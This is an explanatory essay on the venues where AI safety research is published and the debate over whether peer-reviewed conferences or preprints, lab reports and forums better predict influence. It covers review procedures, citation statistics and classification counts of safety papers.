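# Publication venue and influence in AI safety research

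## Where AI safety research is published and who reviews it

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through human misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. They publish in an unusually wide range of places. Some send papers to academic conferences and journals, which have other researchers assess the work before accepting it (peer review). Others post papers on the public archive arXiv, publish reports on their employer's website, or write for online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One project may appear in several of these places.

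Safety researchers disagree about whether a venue's prestige predicts a work's influence, meaning its effect on later research, on what AI developers do, or on policy. The answer matters to authors, who have to decide whether peer review is worth months of waiting. It also matters to readers, who face far more papers than they can check and often use the venue's name as a filter. Many funders filter applicants by their publication lists in much the same way, and if prestige is a poor guide to influence, some of their money goes to the wrong people.

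### Conferences

Machine learning researchers, unlike those in most sciences, publish their main work at conferences. The three that researchers call top-tier are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

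Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, authors submit up to nine pages of main text with their names removed. Reviewers, some of whom have also submitted papers that round, bid for the papers they want to review and may not try to identify the authors. Each reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors respond in writing, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, recommends a decision. A senior area chair then compares decisions across about ten area chairs to keep standards consistent.

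Review at NeurIPS takes about four months. According to the 2026 reviewer calendar for the evaluations and datasets track, which has the same timeline as the main track, reviewing began on 29 May and authors received decisions on 24 September, 118 days later (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference follows in December.

Reviewers can accept a paper without checking all of it. They need not read the supplementary material. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers of theoretical papers should study the core arguments closely enough to reach high confidence, but are not expected to verify every line of a proof. A reviewer who picks the middle of the five confidence levels, "fairly confident", also declares that "Math/other details were not carefully checked." The review form has no field for rerunning an experiment. Acceptance therefore means that several researchers read the paper, judged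 the parts they checked to be sound, and thought it new and important enough to include.

NeurIPS asks reviewers to assess a paper's significance, including whether other people are likely to use its ideas or build on them, which means predicting its influence. If papers at top-tier conferences are more influential, the reviewers may have picked well, or the conference may have drawn attention to the papers they picked. A simple comparison between venues cannot separate these two explanations.

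NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. Authors whose papers are rejected have two weeks to decide whether to make the reviews public. Anyone comparing reviewers' scores with later citations can therefore see the reviews of all accepted papers, but only of those rejected papers whose authors chose to release them.

### Workshops and journals

A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, held alongside a conference, whose organisers choose their own papers. Workshop papers face a looser test than main-track papers, which is why researchers rank workshops, along with minor conferences, as lower-tier venues. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS describes workshop submissions as work in which ideas may be only partly supported or still in progress. NeurIPS is about as selective with workshop proposals as with main-track papers, and accepted 102 of 454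 valid proposals for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026).

The looser review at workshops has some advantages. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that the workshop paper does not count as the formal version of record, and NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to the main conference. Workshops can also favour subjects that a general conference has no particular reason to. A 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

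Journals accept papers all year round. Their editors can send a paper back for revision and wait for the new version, so review has no fixed end date. NeurIPS, by contrast, does not let authors submit a revised paper during the discussion with reviewers. NeurIPS also invites some journal papers to its meeting to give them an audience. It invited 88 in 2026, with 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics* (NeurIPS, 2026). One of the 88 is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose about their models and first appeared as a preprint in October 2023. None of the three journals specialises in safety, though a journal is planned for alignment, the part of the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

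### arXiv, company websites and forums

A preprint is a paper that its authors post before peer review or without it, usually on arXiv. arXiv's moderators check the subject and basic scholarly form but do not referee the argument, so a paper normally appears within days. Preprints and conference papers overlap heavily because authors often post a paper and submit it in the same month. NeurIPS permits this and tells reviewers not to search for the public copy, though it warns that aggressively advertising a paper under review may break its anonymity rules. It also treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when judging whether a submission is new, so a preprint can establish priority over later work even if no reviewer has read it.

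Lab reports are research that an AI developer or research organisation publishes on its own website. The organisation decides what to publish and when, and any checking is done by colleagues or people it invites. Outsiders seldom learn how thorough the checking was. Finding all the reports also takes some effort. In January 2026, Finke tried to compare companies by the volume of their publications in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. A reader replied that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count seemed to have missed.

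Posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum appear immediately. Readers vote and comment afterwards, sometimes in great technical detail, but nobody has to read a given post and no editor decides whether it is correct. A high vote total means that visitors to that forum liked the post. If readers found an error, they may well have pointed it out in the comments.

### Counting citations

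The usual measure of influence within research is the citation count, the number of later works that list a paper in their references. Citation counts are easy to collect and can be compared across thousands of papers. However, they miss most influence on companies and governments, and the databases that supply them handle web pages and forum posts badly.

Citations are spread very unevenly across papers. Suppose nine papers have 5 citations each and a tenth has 955. The average is 100, which describes none of them, and the median is 5. Analysts often replace the count with its logarithm, so that going from 10 citations to 100 counts for as much as going from 100 to 1,000. They usually add one to each count first, since zero has no logarithm. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project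 at Georgetown University, adjusts for this by classing the most-cited 10% of articles from each publication year as top-cited. With such a cut-off, an article just above the line counts the same as the most-cited article of its year.

To say how closely two quantities move together, such as reviewers' scores and citations, researchers report a correlation coefficient. The common version, Pearson's *r*, takes pairs of values *x* and *y* and computes

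$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relation. The square of *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3, which may sound respectable, leaves 91% unaccounted for. And no value of *r* can show that the venue caused the citations.

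Because citation counts are skewed, the choice of correlation coefficient matters. Suppose five invented papers have reviewers' scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and citation counts of 1,000, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Apart from the first paper, higher scores go with more citations. Pearson's *r* on the raw counts is −0.66, because the first paper's 1,000 citations outweigh the rest. On the logarithms of the counts, it is −0.33. Spearman's coefficient, which uses only the papers' rank order, is 0. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one of them could be misled.

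### How many safety papers reach the top-tier conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

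| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth is very uneven by subject. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has 657 papers, and alignment training has 457. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, has 27. Control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has 9. Model organisms, models that researchers train to show a dangerous trait so that they can study it, have 5.

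The data contain only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether those small numbers reflect few submissions or frequent rejection. There is some reason to suspect a bit of both. NeurIPS concedes in its instructions to area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't".

The compilers also searched the papers for links to safety organisations and funders on a list they had drawn up. They found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They call these figures a lower bound. Even so, most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated safety groups, which complicates comparisons between venues. If conference papers on safety are largely written by different people from lab reports and forum posts, differences in influence between these outlets may be due to who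 writes for them.

The count has other limits. A title and an abstract are weak evidence of what a paper is about, and the compilers call the border between safety and its neighbouring classes fuzzy. NeurIPS 2026 is missing, so the count for that year will rise, though the share may not change much because the three conferences have had similar shares. Workshop papers, preprints, lab reports and forum posts are also missing, and the compilers think a large part of the field's work appears there.

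### The count depends on the definition

A larger study shows how much such numbers depend on the definition of safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, and conferences on language processing and AI ethics. The paper mainly argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people, and for that purpose it adopts the narrow definition in large AI developers' safety policies, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

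A language model, told to keep doubtful cases, first labelled 3,172 papers as safety research. A second pass, which required safety to be at least a co-equal aim of the paper, cut this by nearly a third to 2,182. This requirement is hard to apply consistently. When Silva had another company's model repeat the second pass, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.46, where 1 is perfect. An author reviewed 34 of the disputed cases and agreed with the original model in 29.

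On the stricter count, safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the three-conference classification's 6.1% for 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, so they would tend to share mistakes.

A stricter test compares Silva's labels with those of Roytburg and Miller (2025), who defined the field differently. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted robustness, uncertainty and the formal verification of software as safety. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, only 27% kept that label in Silva's first pass. Another 31% moved to reliability, 32% to general machine learning and the remaining tenth to ethics. The two projects agreed on about 81% of ethics papers,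 so they disagree mainly about what "safety" means.

Other definitions are broader. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety research as any work on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. A paper on keeping a tumour detector accurate when a hospital changes its scanners would qualify. Silva would classify that paper as reliability research, so its citations would not count towards any average for safety papers.

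## The case for established peer-reviewed venues

Researchers who want more safety work in conferences and journals give four reasons. Reviewers reject weak papers and improve the ones they accept. Academics outside the safety community read published papers but tend to ignore forum posts. Publications help authors get jobs and grants. Funders, officials and journalists mostly cannot judge technical work themselves, so they need someone competent to judge it for them. Only the reason about outside academics has much direct bearing on influence.

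### Rejecting weak work and improving the rest

In early 2023 a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described on the EA Forum how a shaky claim can become accepted without review. Someone posts an intuition in favour of the claim, and other researchers say it is worth looking into. Once enough people have said so, the claim begins to sound plausible, and researchers start projects that assume it, although nobody has had to defend it to a sceptic who could refuse to publish it.

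His example was the claim that a very advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought it was false and pointed out that no peer-reviewed paper defended it, although one did defend a similar claim about AI trained by reward. The lack of a paper is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people in that community submit papers at all and one defending the claim may never have been written.

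*Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, another forum post, says that readers demanded an extraordinary standard of proof from the paper because it challenged orthodox views. It says the same community had adopted some of its favourite ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them, including differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Reviewers from outside the community would at least have no stake in defending its views.

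Outside reviewers may also recognise when an idea is not new. Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a complaint from language-processing researchers about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. They say the newcomers keep reinventing existing methods because they engage too little with mainstream academic venues.

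The usual evidence that peer review improves papers is what authors report. In Ware and Monkman's 2008 survey of researchers, 89% said that peer review had improved their last published paper. The question left out papers that reviewers had rejected, whose authors may have found review less helpful. Reviewers also miss problems that other readers catch. A paper on trends in AI capabilities received both journal-style reviews and comments on LessWrong. Its author found neither set better in every respect, but the criticism that turned out to be strongest, that growth was faster than exponential, came up only on LessWrong and Twitter.

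Another problem with treating peer review as a filter for truth is that reviewers also judge whether a paper is interesting, which can leave bad arguments unanswered in the journals. The philosopher David Thorstad writes papers criticising effective altruism, the movement that funds much of AI safety. He says leading journals most often reject these papers because referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve comment.

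### Reaching academics outside the safety community

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued in a 2023 LessWrong post that safety researchers should make their work legible to academics, meaning that outsiders can follow and assess it. He had been urging researchers outside universities to submit to machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they gave him three reasons for not submitting. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The others were that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers and that they were too busy to learn.

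Krueger replied that the people worth reaching were the ones researchers did not know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. Researchers who could not write papers should learn, or hire someone who could. If nobody had the time or motivation, he concluded, funders should make their money conditional on legible work. He added, as a cynical afterthought, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to ask them about the work and more skilled outsiders never find its mistakes. Several commenters objected that anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free, and that it was much more likely that people found academic writing tedious. Krueger answered that he was describing an effect of not publishing and was not accusing anyone of intending it.

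One commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed the author was unknown for a reason. Others could not connect the argument to code or mathematics closely enough to tell whether it was wrong.

The most serious objection in the thread came from an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience. He argued that, for some projects, preparing a conference paper would halve the time left for research and for explaining it to colleagues. The harm would be greater if the prospect of review changed what people chose to work on. He thought a jargon-free blog post was about as likely to reach machine-learning researchers as a conference paper, since many conference papers also go almost unread.

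A supporter of publication replied that this calculation leaves out most of the benefit. The author does the work of writing the paper while other people gain from reading it, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish less than would be best for the field. He also thought that his opponent was unusually energetic in contacting academics, and that most forum authors would reach far fewer. But he did not show how much more authors should publish, and a funder would need to know that before making grants depend on publication.

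Both of them saw merit in arXiv. A preprint already has the format, mathematics and discussion of earlier work that academics expect, so the legibility argument is mostly an argument for writing papers. It supports conferences only to the extent that academics ignore papers that have not been through one, and machine learning academics often pay attention to such papers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it takes place.

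### Jobs and grants

A paper at a good conference helps research teams vet applicants who have no friends in the field, and it matters most for those without a doctorate. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when a stranger applies to join his team, he thinks, "Well, now I have to vet you." He doesn't have to do this with someone he already knows. Universities also value such a paper, but they give little weight to a reputation on LessWrong. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post, calls academia bureaucratic, credentialist and slow, but still concludes that AI safety should become a respected academic field.

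The safety community has started to produce its own credentials. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer. Safety organisations probably learn more about a candidate from a place at MATS than from a workshop paper, but university hiring committees may disagree.

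If employers reward publications, authors will produce more of them, sometimes without doing more research. Krueger's critics pointed to academics' habits of splitting one result across several papers, overselling its originality and moving to fashionable subjects. His proposal to tie funding to legible work would put some of the same pressure on AI safety researchers.

Venues are also hard to compare because they affect researchers' careers. Suppose a first paper at NeurIPS gets its author a job at a large AI company, where more people read her later work. The venue has then increased her influence, even if hardly anyone read that first paper.

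### A certificate for people who cannot judge the work

Officials usually cannot check the experiment behind a claim that a safety technique works. If the company that sells the model also wrote the report, they have good reason to want an outside opinion. Peer review can provide one, from reviewers who may be careless but do not work for the company's communications department. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Another former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

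Transformer also argues that peer review, credentials and long training earn scientists public trust, and cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The survey covered scientists in general, so it does not show how much of that confidence comes from peer review, which many respondents may never have thought about.

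In May 2026 an EA Forum post proposed that organisations pay external experts to review their research outside the journal system, to catch errors and to persuade people who do not already share their views. A mathematician replied that the commercial service the post suggested, with its ten-day turnaround, was unrealistic. Journals usually gave the mathematician 60 to 90 days for a review, the most recent review had taken 10 to 15 hours, and the whole process normally lasted at least six months.

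Even a careful commissioned review gives readers little assurance that the work is sound. The organisation has usually decided to publish before it asks for the review, and reviewers have a reason to be lenient if the authors know who they are. They may still find every mistake in the draft, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

The value of a certificate also depends on the expertise of the people who issue it. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* argues that the field has too few experts to assess its work, and that working academics will not take a year or two off to become experts in a strange subject that does little for their careers. It proposes training people gradually and relying on a network of trust in the meantime. That may well be the best available plan, but it does not help officials, who want a certificate because they are outside the network.

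Journals may reject the work without sending it to reviewers. In November 2025 a researcher reported that this had happened seven times to a paper they had co-written on transformative AI, meaning AI with economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. One journal called the results potentially interesting but outside its scope.

Machine learning as a whole also has too few people to review its papers well. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reports that the latest submission cycle of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, received over 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the cycle before. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to take about 60 days to receive 500 submissions and now takes 19. AI tools have made papers easier to produce. Hullman describes a feedback loop in which more erratic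 decisions give sloppy papers a better chance of getting in, so more authors submit them. Decisions were already erratic before the surge. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and often disagreed.

### The argument from what other disciplines do

The Oxford student also had a more ambitious argument, which does not depend on showing that reviewers catch errors. "High-prestige peer review is the best institution ever invented for collaborative truth-seeking," he wrote, and he wanted readers to believe this because it is the conventional answer. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

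1. If a large group is trying about as hard as you are to answer a question, its consensus is more likely to be right than you are.
2. How to check research is a practical question about people and institutions. Many communities have wanted to get it right, and clever reasoning from first principles does not help much.
3. Academic disciplines have nearly all settled on peer review, and governments rely on it when they can.
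4. A small community that prefers forum votes and comments should therefore assume that it is mistaken.

He suggested several reasons why forums might do worse. One was that commenters cannot stop a post from appearing, so its author need not take them very seriously. But he said the conclusion would stand even if all his explanations were wrong. He advised funders and officials to rely on reviewed work. He advised researchers to look through unreviewed work for claims that would matter if true and try to turn them into papers.

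The best reply in the comments was that an institution can be good at spreading without being good at finding the truth. Its spread is evidence of quality only if something connects the two, such as careful design for that purpose, or disciplines finding it easy to try alternatives and switch. The commenter thought neither was true of peer review. The student had already argued that a successful institution does not need a designer, and that critics should say what they would put in its place. Asking for a replacement is fair if someone wants to abolish peer review, but it does not explain why popularity should count in peer review's favour.

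I think the argument has two further weaknesses. The student supported his first step with evidence that averaging many people's estimates gives accurate answers, but averaging works well when people make their mistakes independently. Disciplines copied peer review from one another, often under pressure from the same universities and funders, so its use in fifty disciplines is not fifty independent judgements.

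The other weakness is in his definition of peer review. To answer the objection that Einstein did without it, he counted as peer review any case in which everyone able to understand a work agrees that it is correct. General relativity meets that definition, but so would a preprint or lab report that every competent reader had checked and accepted. His argument therefore supports expert scrutiny wherever it happens, and gives no particular reason to prefer a conference.

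It also matters which convention one defers to. Machine-learning researchers submit to conferences in enormous numbers, but they read and cite preprints without waiting for the decision. A safety researcher who copied them would post to arXiv first and treat acceptance as a bonus. The student's argument holds only as a sensible warning to anyone who wants to replace peer review with something untested, and as reasonable advice for a reader who can't judge a paper herself.

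### Improving, certifying and predicting

Supporters of peer review often switch between three claims that need different evidence: that review improves papers, that acceptance gives readers good reason to trust a paper, and that knowing where a paper appeared helps predict its influence.

Any of these can be true without the others. A minor journal might improve every paper it prints and still have no readers. If a venue accepted every correct paper, interesting or not, acceptance would certify correctness well but predict almost nothing about citations. Acceptance at a conference that picked papers by famous teams on popular subjects could predict citations very well, even if reviewers gave no comments.

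The Oxford student unintentionally gave a real example, a theorem he had published at a leading conference on machine learning theory. He summarised it as proving that a particular design of AI agent, with one parameter set high enough, would reach at least human-level intelligence and not aim to kill everyone. The accompanying Alignment Forum post had 22 upvotes and one comment, which he took as a sign that the community neglects good academic work.

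Hudson, in *All of Rubi J. Hudson's Comments + Replies*, thought the summary left out assumptions that made the result much less relevant to real systems: that someone can build such an agent, that its initial beliefs include the true ones, and that the human mentor it learns from knows what is safe. The student denied that the mentor had to know this, saying that no matter what the mentor was like, the agent would not aim to kill everyone. Hudson maintained that the system was only as safe as its mentor, and they did not resolve the disagreement. The conference's acceptance of the paper was some evidence that the proof was sound, but it did not show whether the theorem mattered for AI safety, and it had not brought the paper many readers on the forum.

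One could test whether review improves papers by giving experts the versions from before and after review, without saying which is which. One could test certification by comparing the rates of errors in accepted and rejected papers. Citation counts are mainly useful for testing prediction, and even there they can mislead. One author reported that the arXiv version of a paper had 97 citations and the peer-reviewed version 7. Counting only citations to the reviewed version would miss most of the paper's influence, but crediting all 104 to the journal would include citations from readers who had probably never opened it.

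## The case for preprints, lab reports and forums

Many safety researchers would rather publish first and let others check the work afterwards. They say that posting is much faster than review, and that public comments expose errors that private review hides. They also complain that conference reviewers often know little about alignment, and that conferences prefer measurable performance gains to conceptual work.

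### Speed

The Alignment Forum opened to the public in 2018 after two months of testing (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). In its founding statement, quoted on an EA Forum page, the developers explained that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. Now that the internet existed, they thought a forum was more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They also wanted to coordinate researchers from many organisations with very different approaches, who could answer one another on a forum the same day.

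NeurIPS takes about four months to review a paper, and rejected authors have to start again elsewhere. By then, the developer of the model they tested may have replaced it. In a comment on Krueger's post *Publish or perish*, someone who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas".

Authors can post a preprint on the day they submit the paper to NeurIPS, so review need not delay readers. The time authors spend preparing a paper is a bigger drawback. One researcher who turned a forum post into an arXiv paper logged 89 hours on the conversion and thought the total was probably closer to 150, or nearly four working weeks. Much of that time went on extra writing, figures and citations, which the researcher thought improved the work, but rewriting it in a scholarly style and fixing the page layout did not.

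### Public comment

The LessWrong post *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, which predates the Alignment Forum, replies to academics who said that without peer review they would be overwhelmed by cranks' work and already refuted ideas. Its author found this easy to avoid on LessWrong by judging articles in their own specialty directly and using votes and other people's comments to decide which others to read.

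The author claimed two advantages for this system. Every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, and only one of them has to recognise that a piece is promising and alert the others. Comments are also public, so people who make careless ones damage their reputations.

A little arithmetic shows why the number of readers matters. If each of *n* specialists independently has a probability *p* of seeing the merit in an unusual paper, the chance that at least one of them does is

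$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each reader independently has a 10% chance of recognizing a paper's value, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three reviewers will recognize it and a 96% chance that at least one of thirty forum readers will. The same calculation applies to finding an error. But if each reader also has a 10% chance of being wrongly impressed, a bad paper has a 96% chance of impressing at least one of the thirty, and the forum then depends on other people to argue back.

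Readers also benefit from seeing the debate over a paper. When a journal rejects a paper because a reviewer found a serious flaw, hardly anyone else learns of the flaw. LSE's *Publish then filter research* (2012) describes a proposal to turn journals into online platforms where each paper is followed by short responses from named referees. NeurIPS already does part of this by publishing reviews, but mainly for accepted papers, whose reviews are less likely to describe serious flaws.

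Public criticism works best when readers can repeat the work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, posted a preprint about its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and within days several groups were trying to reproduce the results. When a lab report is about an unreleased model or private data, outsiders can criticise the reasoning but have to take the measurements on trust. Conference reviewers would have the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer conferences.

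Named comments have a drawback, because a junior researcher who hopes to work at an AI company may not want to criticise its report in public. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, grants that anonymity can help outsiders get papers accepted and insiders get them rejected. It argues that people like peer review because they compare it with "pal review", in which editors favour their friends, when they should compare it with review after publication.

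### Reviewers' expertise and what conferences reward

Conference reviewers are anonymous, so it is hard to test whether they lack expertise in alignment. But they mostly come from the same community as the authors, and in 2022 only about 1% of the papers accepted at the top-tier conferences were about safety, so an unusual alignment argument could easily have gone to reviewers who had never worked on the subject. Safety's share has grown a great deal since then, so the complaint that reviewers lack expertise is probably out of date for popular subjects such as interpretability. It is more plausible for agent foundations, which these conferences rarely publish. Alignment researchers who avoid conferences make the problem worse, since they are less likely to review each other's papers there.

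There is better evidence about what successful conference papers have in common. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues analysed the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every quality the text treated as a merit in research. They also recorded whether the paper mentioned a societal need or a possible harm.

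| Feature of the paper | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Treats performance as a merit | 96% |
| Treats generalisation as a merit | 89% |
| Treats building on past work as a merit | 88% |
| Treats quantitative evidence as a merit | 85% |
| Treats efficiency as a merit | 84% |
| Treats novelty as a merit | 77% |
| Mentions a need in society | 32% |
| Mentions a possible harm | 2% |

A conceptual paper on how a future system might deceive its overseers would do badly by most of these standards. It would have no performance to report and might have little past work to build on. Its main subject would be a possible harm, and 98 of the 100 papers didn't mention any possible harms.

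Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a paper promoted a given value, though agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.45. They agreed more closely on which values were most common.

The choice of papers is the bigger problem for the case against conferences. Birhane and colleagues picked highly cited papers to study work the field admired, and they included no rejected papers. Reviewers may have rejected conceptual work, but researchers may also have seldom submitted or cited it. Birhane and colleagues do point out that authors write these papers to persuade reviewers, so the text is some evidence of what authors think reviewers want.

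The sample also ends in 2019, before nearly all of the growth in safety papers. Many of the newer papers are about interpretability, where the usual aim is to explain a model, not to improve its score. The study is good evidence that conferences once rewarded measurable performance above nearly everything else, but weaker evidence about what they reward now.

Conceptual work had readers on the Alignment Forum. Before the launch, the forum's developers asked invited testers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. The 34 who replied gave new theoretical research on alignment an average of 4.4, compared with 4.2 for research using machine learning.

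### Popularity, silence and votes

Critics of open posting reply that it replaces the reviewers' biases with those of the crowd. *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016), from the blog Simply Statistics, concedes that prestigious journals favour famous authors, but points out that an unknown author can still get a paper into one. It argues that without some curation, what people read would depend on popularity and Twitter followers. It also mentions a simplified experiment in which the accuracy of solutions rose from 39% to 78% after review. That is a good argument for having someone check the work, but comments on a preprint might do this too.

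Times Higher Education's *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse* predicts that good papers would be very hard to find if researchers abolished journals and uploaded everything. Part of its proposed remedy is to let readers comment on papers and rate them in public. LessWrong already does something similar, but it is less clear whether enough competent people take part.

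Many posts probably get no expert reading. When the Alignment Forum was almost three years old, it had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*. That is an average of 4.5 comments per post, but some posts got none, and some comments will have been brief thanks or the author's own replies. A paper sent out for review at a conference gets several written assessments, even if some are poor. One commenter on *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* said that important flaws in an article had been found by two anonymous reviewers who might have ignored it if it had simply appeared online.

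Another commenter said that sorting good work from crank work took so much effort that academics had stopped trying, as the commenter had on LessWrong. The post's author suggested that busy academics read only posts that already had many upvotes or praise from people they trusted. That advice is sensible, but it weakens much of the case for forums. If most specialists wait for recommendations, an unknown author may have three expert readers instead of thirty, and the chance that at least one of them sees the post's merit falls back to 27%.

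Getting no response can also stop people from writing. A prolific LessWrong contributor found it very discouraging to post an idea and hear nothing back, and thought that publications and citations might at least give researchers some status. The post's author, who had devised a theory of rational choice called updateless decision theory, admitted to caring about status too. The author thought the theory would probably not exist without online forums, which had supplied motivation and feedback.

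Votes are a poor substitute for expert comments, because readers may upvote a post for its quality, its conclusion or its author. The Alignment Forum tries to deal with this by keeping a separate score based on its members' votes. It started with 50 to 100 members, mostly from a handful of research organisations. Their votes are better informed than the general public's, but people from so few organisations probably share many assumptions, and a post that questions them may still score badly.

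Forum discussion might also get worse if more depended on it. When a commenter proposed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, award grants based on mailing-list discussions, the post's author objected that online discussions probably work partly because no money depends on them. The author wanted safety organisations to keep a variety of cultures, and opposed making academic publication a condition of funding, a requirement similar to one Krueger later proposed.

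*The dance of the naked emperors*, an essay on scientific publishing, also argues for variety. It says that reviewing everything before publication is a recent and historically odd practice, and that anyone requiring it of everyone should first be extremely sure of it. If that history is right, scientists managed for a long time without universal review, which weakens the Oxford student's appeal to convention.

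### Gatekeepers at arXiv

Authors who avoid conferences may still have to satisfy arXiv's moderators. According to Data & Society, arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, describes its filter as less "peer review" than "career review". An experienced moderator could often tell at a glance whether a paper engaged with its field's literature and methods. That is harder now that anyone can use AI to make a paper look professional.

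arXiv's moderators also want results. *Moderating principles* (2022), on arXiv's computer-science section, says that short papers that sketch an idea without substantive results do not qualify, even if the idea is new and a workshop has published the paper. Some conceptual safety work fits that description. One LessWrong commenter complained that arXiv had refused AI safety papers and disliked independent researchers without doctorates, but another had never had this trouble, even with a paper they considered weak.

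Posting papers to arXiv became harder in 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. Independent researchers had no such address, so the change mainly affects newcomers at universities. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text with obvious signs that they never checked it, such as invented references. After the ban, their papers must be accepted by a journal or conference before they can be posted to arXiv, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

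On 1 October arXiv also limited everyone to two new submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap and reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, nearly twice as many as in September 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps run arXiv, said that a flood of poor papers from a few authors was delaying good ones by days or weeks, according to the Chinese news report *AI 灌水稿激增* (IT之家, 2026). Even with those delays, arXiv publishes papers much faster than a conference does.

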